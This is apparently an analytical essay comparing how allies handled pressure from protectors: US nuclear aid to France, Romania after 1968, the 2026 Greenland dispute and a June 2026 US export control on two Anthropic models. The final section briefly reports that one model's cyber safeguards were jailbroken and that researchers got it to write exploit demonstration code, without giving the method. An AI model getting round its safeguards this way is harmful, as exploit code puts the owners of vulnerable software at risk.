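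The next step was to help French weapons get through Soviet defences. In March 1973, a memorandum from Kissinger to Defense Secretary Elliot Richardson authorised the Pentagon to share information about Soviet anti-missile systems. It also allowed the Pentagon to sell France small machines that simulate the effects of a nuclear explosion, and to advise on hardening missiles, silos and re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Radiation from a nuclear-armed interceptor can disable an incoming missile without a direct hit, so the French needed to know which materials would withstand it.

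Nixon offered more when he met Pompidou in Iceland on 1 June 1973. He said that the United States had an interest in independent French and British nuclear forces, and that his offer carried no "political price". That summer Kissinger received Robert Galley, the French armed forces minister, in California. Galley had come from the CEA and been the first head of the Plan Calcul, so he knew the effects of the American embargo better than most ministers. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, Kissinger offered to discuss the weaknesses of the French force frankly and to let France use American underground test facilities.

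Kissinger's memorandum to Ford on the cooperation programmes shows that in January 1975 the French sent a list of requests, including help with warhead design, tests of French nuclear devices in Nevada and an assessment of how well their weapons would survive a Soviet attack. Ford approved part of the list that June. In *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, he allowed help with the M-4, a new submarine missile, including its guidance, propellants and flight tests. He also allowed advice on fitting several warheads to one missile, provided that it did not help France aim each warhead at a separate target.

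### "Negative guidance"

The public learned of this cooperation in 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman described it in the journal *Foreign Policy*. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that works to get government records declassified, later obtained many of the documents.

Ullman also described a practice called negative guidance. American law prevented officials from giving France a warhead design, but a French scientist could describe several approaches and an American could say which were wrong. Soutou thinks the help with design probably went no further.

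Such a hint can save a lot of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that French designers had four ideas, that only one would work, and that each took a year to try. If they tried them in random order, they would need two and a half years on average to reach the right one. If an American ruled out the other three at the start, they would need one year, and the Americans would not have handed over any drawings. But the method only helps a country that already has the right idea among its own, which Soutou takes as the general lesson. France had to make a very large effort and discover most of the science by itself before anyone could help it in this way.

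The legal limit was easy to cross in practice. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French re-entry vehicle materials, hoping to expose them to an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada. In September 1975 it wanted to include them in a test planned for October without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt supported the idea but warned that the French needed only a simple confirmation that the materials were acceptable, and that it would be extremely difficult to stop an "overenthusiastic" member of the Pentagon's staff from giving it to them. Kissinger approved the test. In May 1976 Ford rejected a suggestion to keep it from Giscard and apparently told him about it himself.

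On 1 August 1975 Giscard complained to Ford in person that the missile talks were going "very slowly" and asked for negative guidance on submarines and on missiles carrying separately targeted warheads. Washington still withheld help on other subjects. That November Sonnenfeldt told a French official that American law ruled out help with a warhead's trigger, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

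### What Washington wanted in return

Part of the American interest was in making French weapons safer and tougher, which Soutou explains reduced the risk of France launching a nuclear strike too early in a crisis. A president who expects his missiles to survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire them quickly.

The Americans also wanted political favours. Three days after his offer in Iceland, Nixon licensed the export of technology from the B-1 bomber's engine for a civil jet engine that General Electric was developing with the French firm SNECMA. In return, France had to protect the technology and agree not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. The engine, the CFM56, became one of the most successful jet engines ever built, so the French gained a great deal for a modest concession.

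The United States made its nuclear help conditional within nine months of Nixon's promise to ask for nothing in return. In February 1974 France refused to go along with American plans at an energy conference in Washington, and in March the Pentagon held back new projects and slowed or froze existing ones. Schlesinger did not agree to resume cooperation until February 1975. Kissinger told him then that they should "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from early 1975 records that Kissinger also told Ford they wanted something in return for the help, and Ford suggested cooperation on energy.

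In June 1974, during the freeze, France received recognition that required no sacrifice from the United States. NATO's members adopted the Ottawa declaration, which described the British and French nuclear forces as capable of playing "a deterrent role of their own" and strengthening the deterrence of the whole alliance. McNamara had dismissed such forces twelve years earlier. Pelopidas and Philippe, in *Unfit for purpose*, count the declaration among the changes that made the French force more credible from 1974. France did not have to put any weapon under NATO's command. In return for the recognition, it accepted a text in which its force served the allies as a group, which departed from Ailleret's defence without a preferred enemy.

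By 1976 Washington most wanted France to stop selling other countries the means to make bombs. A French company had agreed to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Kissinger hoped that approving the Control Data 7600 computer would encourage France to accept tighter rules on such exports. But his advisers had written the previous September that one computer was probably not enough to change French policy.

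They seem to have been right. In March 1976 Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, about the Pakistani plant. According to the State Department's summaries for 1976, Sauvagnargues replied that he saw no reason not to sign the agreements that week and called the American campaign "tendentious". Ford decided on the computer two months later anyway. France did move towards stricter export rules from 1976, but Soutou attributes this mainly to India's nuclear test of 1974, Jimmy Carter's election campaign and Giscard's recovery of control over nuclear policy from his prime minister, Jacques Chirac.

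### Cooperation or dependence

The timing suggests that the French effort earned the American help. Soutou points out that the help began only after France had tested a hydrogen bomb and always remained much more limited than the help given to Britain. But Nixon took office five months after that test and de Gaulle resigned three months later, so a change of leaders could explain the timing just as well. Kissinger's request of May 1976 is stronger evidence because he gave his reasons. He argued that the French programme was now so advanced that he doubted what another refusal would achieve. Each French success had made the embargo less useful to Washington and left it with less to lose by cooperating.

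By withholding help, the United States could delay improvements to France's next generation of nuclear weapons, but it could not disable the existing ones. When American help stopped during the freeze of 1974, France brought its third missile submarine into service and tested only its own weapons. An assistant to Schlesinger noted that French leaders did not find the safety programme particularly valuable. The M-4 missile entered service in 1985 with six warheads. France might have built it without American advice, perhaps later or with less confidence that the warheads would get past Soviet defences.

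Both governments worked hard to hide the arrangement. The French asked for a cover story for the missile talks and did not want even the British to know about them. The French government had good reason for secrecy, because it had told voters for years that the force was independent and would have struggled to explain why its engineers were consulting the Pentagon.

The cooperation also required the French to reveal how their weapons worked, because the Americans could not give useful advice otherwise. One declassified plan in the Wilson Center Digital Archive provided for a small American team to criticise France's own analysis of its missile force. The talks scheduled for October 1975 were mainly for the French to describe the M-4 and their recent missile tests. Sharing this information was riskier for an all-azimuths force than for one aimed only at Moscow. If relations had later broken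 down, the United States would have known a good deal about the weapons France was relying on to deter it.

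## Two allies under pressure from their protector: Romania after 1968 and Denmark in 2026

Washington withheld technology from France and pressed it for favours, but it never threatened to attack, so nobody knows how France's hedge would have worked in a crisis. Romania and Denmark had no nuclear weapons, and both had reason to fear their protector's army. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Romania's leaders thought they might be next. In January 2026 the United States refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory of about 57,000 people.

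### Romania in August 1968

Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet counterpart to NATO, but by 1968 it had been loosening its ties for a decade. Soviet troops left the country in 1958. In April 1964 the Romanian Communist Party declared that every party had the right to decide its own policy. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who came to power the next year, used that declaration to justify his stand in 1968, according to the Wilson Center. De Gaulle encouraged this independence and made a state visit to Romania in May 1968.

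Documents from Romania's military archives show that Moscow never asked Ceaușescu to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia, though many accounts say he refused. The Soviet leaders had already left Romania out of the meetings where other Warsaw Pact members discussed Dubček's reforms, probably because they expected it to object.

The party leadership met to discuss the invasion on 21 August, hours after the tanks crossed the border, according to the minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Record of the Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1968). Ceaușescu then denounced the invasion to a huge crowd in Bucharest. *Romania’s attitude towards the “Prague Spring”*, on the educational site Hi-story Lessons, recounts how his government mobilised the army, armed a militia called the Patriotic Guards and looked for support abroad. The historian Dan Cătănuş writes in *Zile de cumpănă* that this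 was the first time Romania's Communist leaders had considered fighting the Soviet Union.

The Patriotic Guards marched in the national day parade on 23 August, two days after Ceaușescu announced them. The historian Petre Otu told Radio Romania International that Ceaușescu had known the invasion was coming and had prepared the units in secret. Otu was relying on memoirs, but his account is plausible because two days is very little time to arm and drill a militia.

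Romania received little foreign support. On 24 August Ceaușescu met Tito, the Yugoslav president, and they discussed whether the Romanian army could retreat into Yugoslavia if Soviet forces occupied Romania. Tito wanted the Romanians to disarm first and then accept internment, and he advised Ceaușescu to negotiate with Moscow. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection of papers on military history, treats these conditions as a refusal of any real help. Western governments mostly waited to see what would happen. President Johnson warned publicly on 30 August against further aggression in Eastern Europe but promised Romania nothing. By then Ceaușescu had moderated his position and was trying to repair relations with Moscow.

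### Making Romania hard to occupy

The Czechoslovak army had stayed in its barracks, and Soviet leaders had claimed that Czechoslovak officials invited them in. Romania wanted to rule out both. Its national defence law of December 1972 made resistance the duty of the whole population and forbade anyone to accept surrender or foreign occupation. The Soviets could not expect to win by arresting Ceaușescu and getting a more cooperative official to accept occupation. By the 1980s the Patriotic Guards had about 700,000 members, several times as many as the regular armed forces.

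This approach partly avoids the danger of national suicide that Perrin saw in the French bomb. A Romanian leader who ordered resistance would have started a terrible war, but most Romanians could expect to survive it. His threat was smaller than the French one but easier to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on an attacker, who thinks it 5 per cent likely. The expected loss is 5. If guerrilla resistance would inflict a loss of only 20 but the attacker thinks it 50 per cent likely, the expected loss is 10. The threat of resistance does not deter an attacker willing to accept the losses. Hungarians killed about 700 Soviet soldiers in 1956 but did not stop the invasion.

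Romania also restricted Warsaw Pact exercises. It had last hosted manoeuvres with foreign troops in 1962, and after 1968 it generally allowed only staff exercises, in which officers work with maps, and sent staff or observers to exercises abroad. Czechoslovakia's experience had shown that a government might struggle to get its protector's troops to leave once it had admitted them. Soviet units arrived there for an exercise in June 1968 and stayed for weeks after it had finished.

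Moscow disliked all this. In February 1970 General Sergei Shtemenko, the Warsaw Pact's chief of staff, spoke imperiously to a senior Romanian officer, and Brezhnev accused Ceaușescu to his face of planning to leave the Pact. Romania remained a member until it dissolved.

### Was Moscow deterred?

Available evidence suggests that the Soviet Union and its allies did not intend to attack Romania during the invasion of Czechoslovakia or immediately afterwards. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* describes Romania as a secondary objective for the Warsaw Pact, which did not necessarily need force to end Romanian dissent. But a firm answer depends on documents in Soviet archives.

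Moscow had good reasons to treat Czechoslovakia and Romania differently. Dubček had abolished censorship and was loosening the Communist Party's control, while Ceaușescu kept strict one-party rule and annoyed Moscow mainly with his foreign policy. Czechoslovakia also bordered West Germany, whereas Romania bordered no NATO country, so losing Romania would have exposed Soviet forces much less.

Romania's survival is weak evidence that total defence deters a protector. If the Soviet leaders had no plan to invade, Romania's mobilisation cannot have made them abandon one. It might have discouraged them from making one later, but few documents would show this. The evidence that Moscow influenced Romania is somewhat better, since Ceaușescu softened his language within days even though no Soviet soldiers crossed the border.

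### What Washington demanded of Denmark

Denmark was a far more obedient ally than Romania. It lost 44 soldiers in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001. Under a 1951 agreement it let the United States run military bases in Greenland, although by 2026 the Americans had only about 200 soldiers there, at Pituffik in the north-west.

Trump had wanted to buy Greenland since 2019. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, he refused to rule out military or economic coercion to get it. Denmark privately told his team it was willing to improve Greenland's security or accept more American troops, according to Axios' *Trump's Greenland threats leave allies sweating* (2026). That March, Vice President JD Vance promised to respect the island's sovereignty and not to use force, but Trump undercut him soon afterwards.

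The pressure increased in December 2025, when Trump appointed the governor of Louisiana, Jeff Landry, as special envoy to Greenland. On 3 January 2026 American forces entered Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Within days the White House again described military force as an option for Greenland, although the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim was to buy it. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover would end NATO. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for an attack by one member on another, and the alliance decides by consensus, so Washington could have blocked a joint response.

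### Soldiers, explosives and an exercise

Denmark had already held confidential talks with European allies about sending troops to Greenland later in 2026. The operation in Venezuela changed the timetable, according to the British radio station LBC, which summarised an investigation by the Danish public broadcaster DR based on 12 senior government and military sources.

The first European soldiers arrived in Greenland in mid-January for an exercise called Arctic Endurance. France and Germany each sent about 15 people, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands two each, and Britain one officer. By 19 January Denmark had added about 200 soldiers, roughly half in Nuuk, the capital, and half at Kangerlussuaq, which has one of the island's main airfields. Eleven other European countries eventually took part in some way. Italy, whose defence minister compared the deployment to the start of a joke, stayed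 out, as did Poland.

Danish commanders said publicly that the exercise was about Russia, and Denmark invited the Americans to join. Like Ailleret's refusal to name an enemy, this gave both governments a way to avoid an open quarrel. Danish sources later described the force as a tripwire, a deployment too small to win a battle but whose loss would draw the countries that sent it into the fighting. American soldiers in West Germany had served the same purpose against the Soviet army.

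Later reports revealed more serious preparations. Fox News' *US should get 'some benefit' from Greenland, Vance says* (2026) reports that DR saw a military operations order of 13 January that included explosives to destroy runways. The runways were at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq, and the soldiers also brought donated blood to treat the wounded, according to Ukrainian News' *Denmark deploying troops and preparing to blow up airstrips in Greenland*. DR's sources had no intelligence that the United States was preparing an attack.

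Destroying the runways would have slowed an invasion but not prevented one. The Americans had their own long runway at Pituffik, about 1,500 km from Nuuk, and could have brought troops by sea. The explosives could deter Washington only if someone there knew about them. American intelligence may well have noticed, but DR's account shows only what Denmark did in secret. The arrival of the European soldiers, by contrast, was public.

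### The tariff threat and the EU's answer

Trump responded to the soldiers on Saturday 17 January by announcing a 10 per cent tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other countries that had sent personnel in solidarity with it: Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Finland. The tariff would start on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent on 1 June and remain until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland.

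The EU had a law for this situation, the anti-coercion instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first has up to four months to examine the case. The member states then have about two months to decide whether coercion has occurred, and the EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates. Countermeasures include tariffs, limits on investment and the exclusion of foreign companies from public contracts.

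Member states decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A single government friendly to Washington therefore cannot block a decision, although it can on most questions of EU foreign policy. But the procedure was too slow to produce countermeasures before 1 February, and it could not directly help Britain or Norway, which are outside the EU.

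The EU did not start the procedure. On 18 January its ambassadors instead discussed tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, a package left over from an earlier trade dispute that they could have used much sooner. On 21 January the European Parliament's negotiators suspended work on a trade deal with the United States. Bernd Lange, chair of the parliament's trade committee, wrote that sovereignty and territorial integrity were at stake, according to Wealth Professional's *Trump drops Greenland tariff threat after “framework” deal claim*.

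Share prices fell sharply on Tuesday 20 January, the first day of trading in New York after the tariff announcement. Monday had been a public holiday.

### What changed Trump's mind on 21 January

Trump reversed himself twice that Wednesday at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the reversals may have had different causes. In his speech he said of Greenland, "I won't use force", as Quartz reported. But he still demanded immediate negotiations to acquire the island and told the allies that if they refused, "we will remember", according to Fortune (2026). The tariffs were still due to start on 1 February. He dropped them later that day, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and announced the framework of a future deal.

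The most direct evidence about the first reversal comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Reuters' *Trump reversal on Greenland followed push by aides against military option* (2026), citing two people with knowledge of the conversations, reports that Trump's aides had been trying to accommodate his demands while calming the allies. The aides shared his wish to acquire Greenland but disagreed about how, and in most White House meetings more of them urged caution than wanted force, according to StratNews Global, which drew partly on Reuters' reporting. Trump decided against force after General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out options and the likely effects of using it, according to NBC News' *Trump sought Greenland deal that would hand U.S. more control over security*.

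These accounts leave some doubt about how close Trump had come to using force. The White House sources knew of no serious discussion of military options, which is hard to reconcile with Caine's briefing unless that briefing was short or known to few people. A European diplomat told NBC News that Washington had privately signalled to allies that Greenland would not be another Venezuela. The threat may have been mostly a bargaining tactic, in which case European soldiers had no invasion to deter. The aides also had an interest in taking credit for restraining the president.

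Economic worries may also have played a part. Brookings' *What follows President Trump’s decision to step back* (2026) judged that Trump probably ruled out force because he was worried about falling shares and EU retaliation. The same worries could explain why he dropped the tariffs, whose announcement had set off the fall in shares. In April 2025 he had paused other tariffs after government bonds fell, and said he had been watching the bond market. But no one present has said on record that the fall in shares decided the matter this time. Trump credited his talk with Rutte, who disclosed little about what they had agreed. Calling the talk a framework also gave Trump something to show for the retreat.

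Carleton University in Canada published a longer list of causes for Trump's reversal: hostile opinion polls, Republicans threatening to revolt, European reinforcements and possible economic retaliation. In a YouGov poll, 73 per cent of Americans opposed an invasion and 8 per cent supported one. Moore (2026) reported for NPR that in early January Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said he would introduce a resolution to block an invasion. All of this came before the reversal and made an attack less attractive, but the evidence that any one of them changed Trump's mind is circumstantial. This is also true of the European soldiers, whose arrival had at first provoked him to threaten tariffs.

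### The report about Canada

The day before Trump's speech, the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail reported that Canada's armed forces had modelled their response to an American invasion. Trump had repeatedly called Canada a possible 51st state. The newspaper cited two unnamed senior officials, who thought such an invasion unlikely, according to AFP's *Canada military models response to US invasion* (2026).

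In the model, Canada could not stop a conventional attack, and American forces might overrun it within days. Small groups of irregular soldiers or armed civilians would then wage an insurgency like those in Afghanistan. Some headlines overstated what the military had done. Euromaidan Press' *Canada prepares for US invasion* said the military had created plans, but the original report, in a passage that The Canary quoted, had distinguished a conceptual model from a plan with orders for carrying it out. Ian Bradbury, who has worked on contingency planning for government, called the coverage alarmist and said that armed forces routinely examine very unlikely events.

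The report is credible, but it rests on anonymous officials and does not show that Canada expected or prepared for a war. Canada had worked out on paper an idea similar to the one behind Romania's militia, but it had not trained or armed hundreds of thousands of citizens to carry it out, and the threat is much weaker without them.

### The settlement

The January framework did not settle who would control Greenland. At a NATO summit in Ankara in July, Trump repeated that the United States should control it, and Frederiksen again refused. Meanwhile, American, Danish and Greenlandic officials had been negotiating quietly, and on 22 September Trump, Frederiksen and the Greenlandic prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed an agreement in New York.

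The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also lets the United States expand Pituffik and set up new defence areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east. Either side may propose more areas. If they cannot agree on the details within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

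Denmark can argue that this procedure requires its consent to each new base, while the United States can argue that it already has the right to the bases and only the details are unsettled. The first serious disagreement will probably show how much control Denmark kept.

The agreement has no end date, and if Greenland becomes independent it will stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). Only NATO members may have military installations on the island. Trump had announced that the deal gave the United States "permanent control over security", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* (2026). ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026) reports that he did not answer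 when reporters at the signing asked whether acquiring Greenland was now ruled out.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Sweden Herald's *Greenland’s Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The only remaining step was a diplomatic note to Washington, which would bring the agreement into force, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). At the start of December 2026 the dispute was therefore settled on paper, but Trump had not publicly given up his wish to own the island.

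It is not obvious what Trump's threats gained him. Denmark had offered a larger American presence in January 2025, before he made most of them. He did get permanent terms that would survive Greenlandic independence, which Denmark might not have granted so readily to a more patient president.

### Romania and Denmark compared

Romania could have inflicted heavier losses on an invader than Denmark could. It had a large army, a militia and a population that Ceaușescu had told to resist, while Denmark had a few hundred soldiers in Greenland. Denmark's advantage was economic, because it belonged to the European Union, whose trade with the United States was large enough for a quarrel to frighten investors. Romania had no comparable economic leverage over Moscow.

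Both governments were fairly resolute, but neither defied its protector completely. Ceaușescu toned down his rhetoric and stayed in the Warsaw Pact. Denmark refused to sell Greenland but accepted more American bases there. Romania kept its protector's soldiers out, while Denmark let more in. Denmark's choice makes sense if its main danger comes from Russia. But if another American president tries to take Greenland, Denmark will find it harder to resist with several American bases already on the island.

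Denmark also had much stronger support from other countries than Romania did. Tito offered to intern the Romanian army, whereas a dozen European governments publicly took Denmark's side and several risked tariffs by doing so. That support was most useful in trade, where the EU could act as a bloc. In a war over Greenland, the value of a few dozen allied soldiers would have depended on their governments' willingness to fight the United States, which nobody tested.

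The protectors' domestic politics differed even more. Trump faced elections, an opposition party and a stock market, none of which Soviet leaders had to deal with, and advisers who disagreed with him could brief reporters. Allies of a democracy therefore have more ways to apply pressure, but the result depends on whether American voters and investors care about the dispute.

There is no good evidence that the protector had decided to attack in either case, so neither shows a small ally deterring such an attack. The tariffs come closer to a real test, since Trump had set a date and a rate before he withdrew them. But his opponents had two weeks to respond between the announcement and the first payment, and the tariffs would have hurt American importers as well as Europeans. A protector can cut off a technology much faster, as the United States did with two AI models that June.

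## June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign access to two AI models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners, and it made no exception for allies. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that several accounts call it the first export control on particular AI models rather than on the chips that run them. It took away a product that people in allied countries were already using, whereas in the 1960s Washington had refused French weapons designers computers they did not yet have.

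### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters to block requests that might help someone attack a computer network. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws, so a model that is good at finding them is useful to both.

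On 10 June a well-known figure claimed on the social network X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards ("jailbroken" it). Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, also got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the Amazon report as the cause of the government's order. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

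A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, 11:21 pm in Brussels. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, estimates that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

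Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country. The essay also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the model's files, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions.

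Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued the same day, the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

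Anthropic later tested the Amazon exploit on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did little to keep the technique from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi.

### What allied users lost

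The public in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, from the evening of 12 June until Anthropic began restoring it on 1 July. They could still use Anthropic's earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors' products. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so losing it was an inconvenience for most businesses.

The loss of Mythos 5 was potentially more serious because its users were defending hospitals, power grids and water systems. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that, before the order, Anthropic had given select organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos to scan their systems for flaws. Many of them had probably done most of that work with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 was so new. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

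Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* identifies ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as the intended user. ENISA can hardly have come to depend on the model in so short a time. But any flaw it might have found in June stayed open longer, and an attacker with a comparable tool could have found it in the meantime.

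Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

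### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The approved organisations were American, so a French engineer working for one of them could use Mythos 5 while a French hospital could not.

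Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. According to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for these and future models.

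As its side of the bargain, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. It promised American officials access before release to future models that advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for their tests. It made no similar promise to allied governments, so Washington would learn more about new models, and learn it sooner, than the allies whose access it had cut off.

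Allied users also waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations and asking the government to let it add foreign partners. It was unclear whether the EU would be among them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, also restricted access to a new model, at the administration's request but without an export order. On 26 June it said that for a temporary period it would release the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers approved by the government, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the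 government picking the customers".

### The talks on "trusted partners"

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met at Evian in France. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, several delegations discussed a way around the order with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that the idea was to give selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models.

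French President Emmanuel Macron raised the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who were at the summit, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped to coordinate closely with Washington because the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). He added that Europe needed to catch up.

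The talks produced no agreement. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* described them as exploratory. Even if they had succeeded, Washington would have decided who was trusted and could presumably have changed its mind. Macron was asking for continued use of an American product, which was an odd position for the country of de Gaulle, who had wanted either a say in how the Americans used their weapons or weapons of his own. That may have been realistic, since European companies had nothing as capable to offer, but continued use would have made a quarrel with Washington more damaging to France.

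### Pax Silica and the missing guarantee

Meanwhile, the EU was joining Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other materials for AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia had already joined. Paulic reports in *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* that France had prevented the EU's governments from approving negotiations on 27 March because it feared that the group would mainly serve American economic interests and leave the United States too dominant in technology. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France even described the group as an attempt to colonise Europe, though it disputed reports that it alone had held up the decision.

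France gave way after receiving assurances that the declaration was not legally binding, that the member states would guide the Commission's part in it, and that the EU would keep its own export rules (Agence Europe, *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*). *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Paris also received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip technology, such as those on the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML.

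Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) records that the EU's governments approved membership on 3 June. This was nine days before the order against Anthropic, so France did not drop its objection in response to the cut-off or in exchange for ending it. But the Commission signed while the order was still in force. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, flew to the United States on 23 June, and the Commission announced the signature on 25 June.

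Viola's main request in Washington was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. Reiners writes that Viola came back without even an informal guarantee. Before the order, the Commission had assumed that a joint statement from August 2025 already secured its access to chips, and had planned only to ask for confirmation.

The United States had been more generous to a country that is not a treaty ally. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the Trump administration promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it kept to agreed security terms, and that officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez points out that the promise is not a law, so a later administration could break it, though with some damage to its reputation.

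Snyder argued that a firm promise reduces a protector's leverage, which would be one reason to refuse the EU. The officials involved may have had a simpler reason: Washington had not yet settled the rules for releasing new models at home, so they could hardly guarantee Europeans a product that Americans might not get.

The rules did not become much clearer over the summer. By August the administration had written a framework for working with companies before they released their most capable models, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 summit. That describes the growing scrutiny of new models better than the treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had needed no export licence since 30 June.

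### Coercion or improvisation?

Many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their technology. Chavez uses the term for the power to disable a system by withholding the access or updates it needs to run. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, had said in June that one aim of the EU's new technology laws was to ensure nobody had such a switch over critical systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote that Europe was becoming a "digital colony between two AI empires", in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026).

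Reiners thinks these fears were overblown. He sees the order as a knee-jerk response to a jailbreak and believes officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would not start by making one of America's most successful companies switch off its own service.

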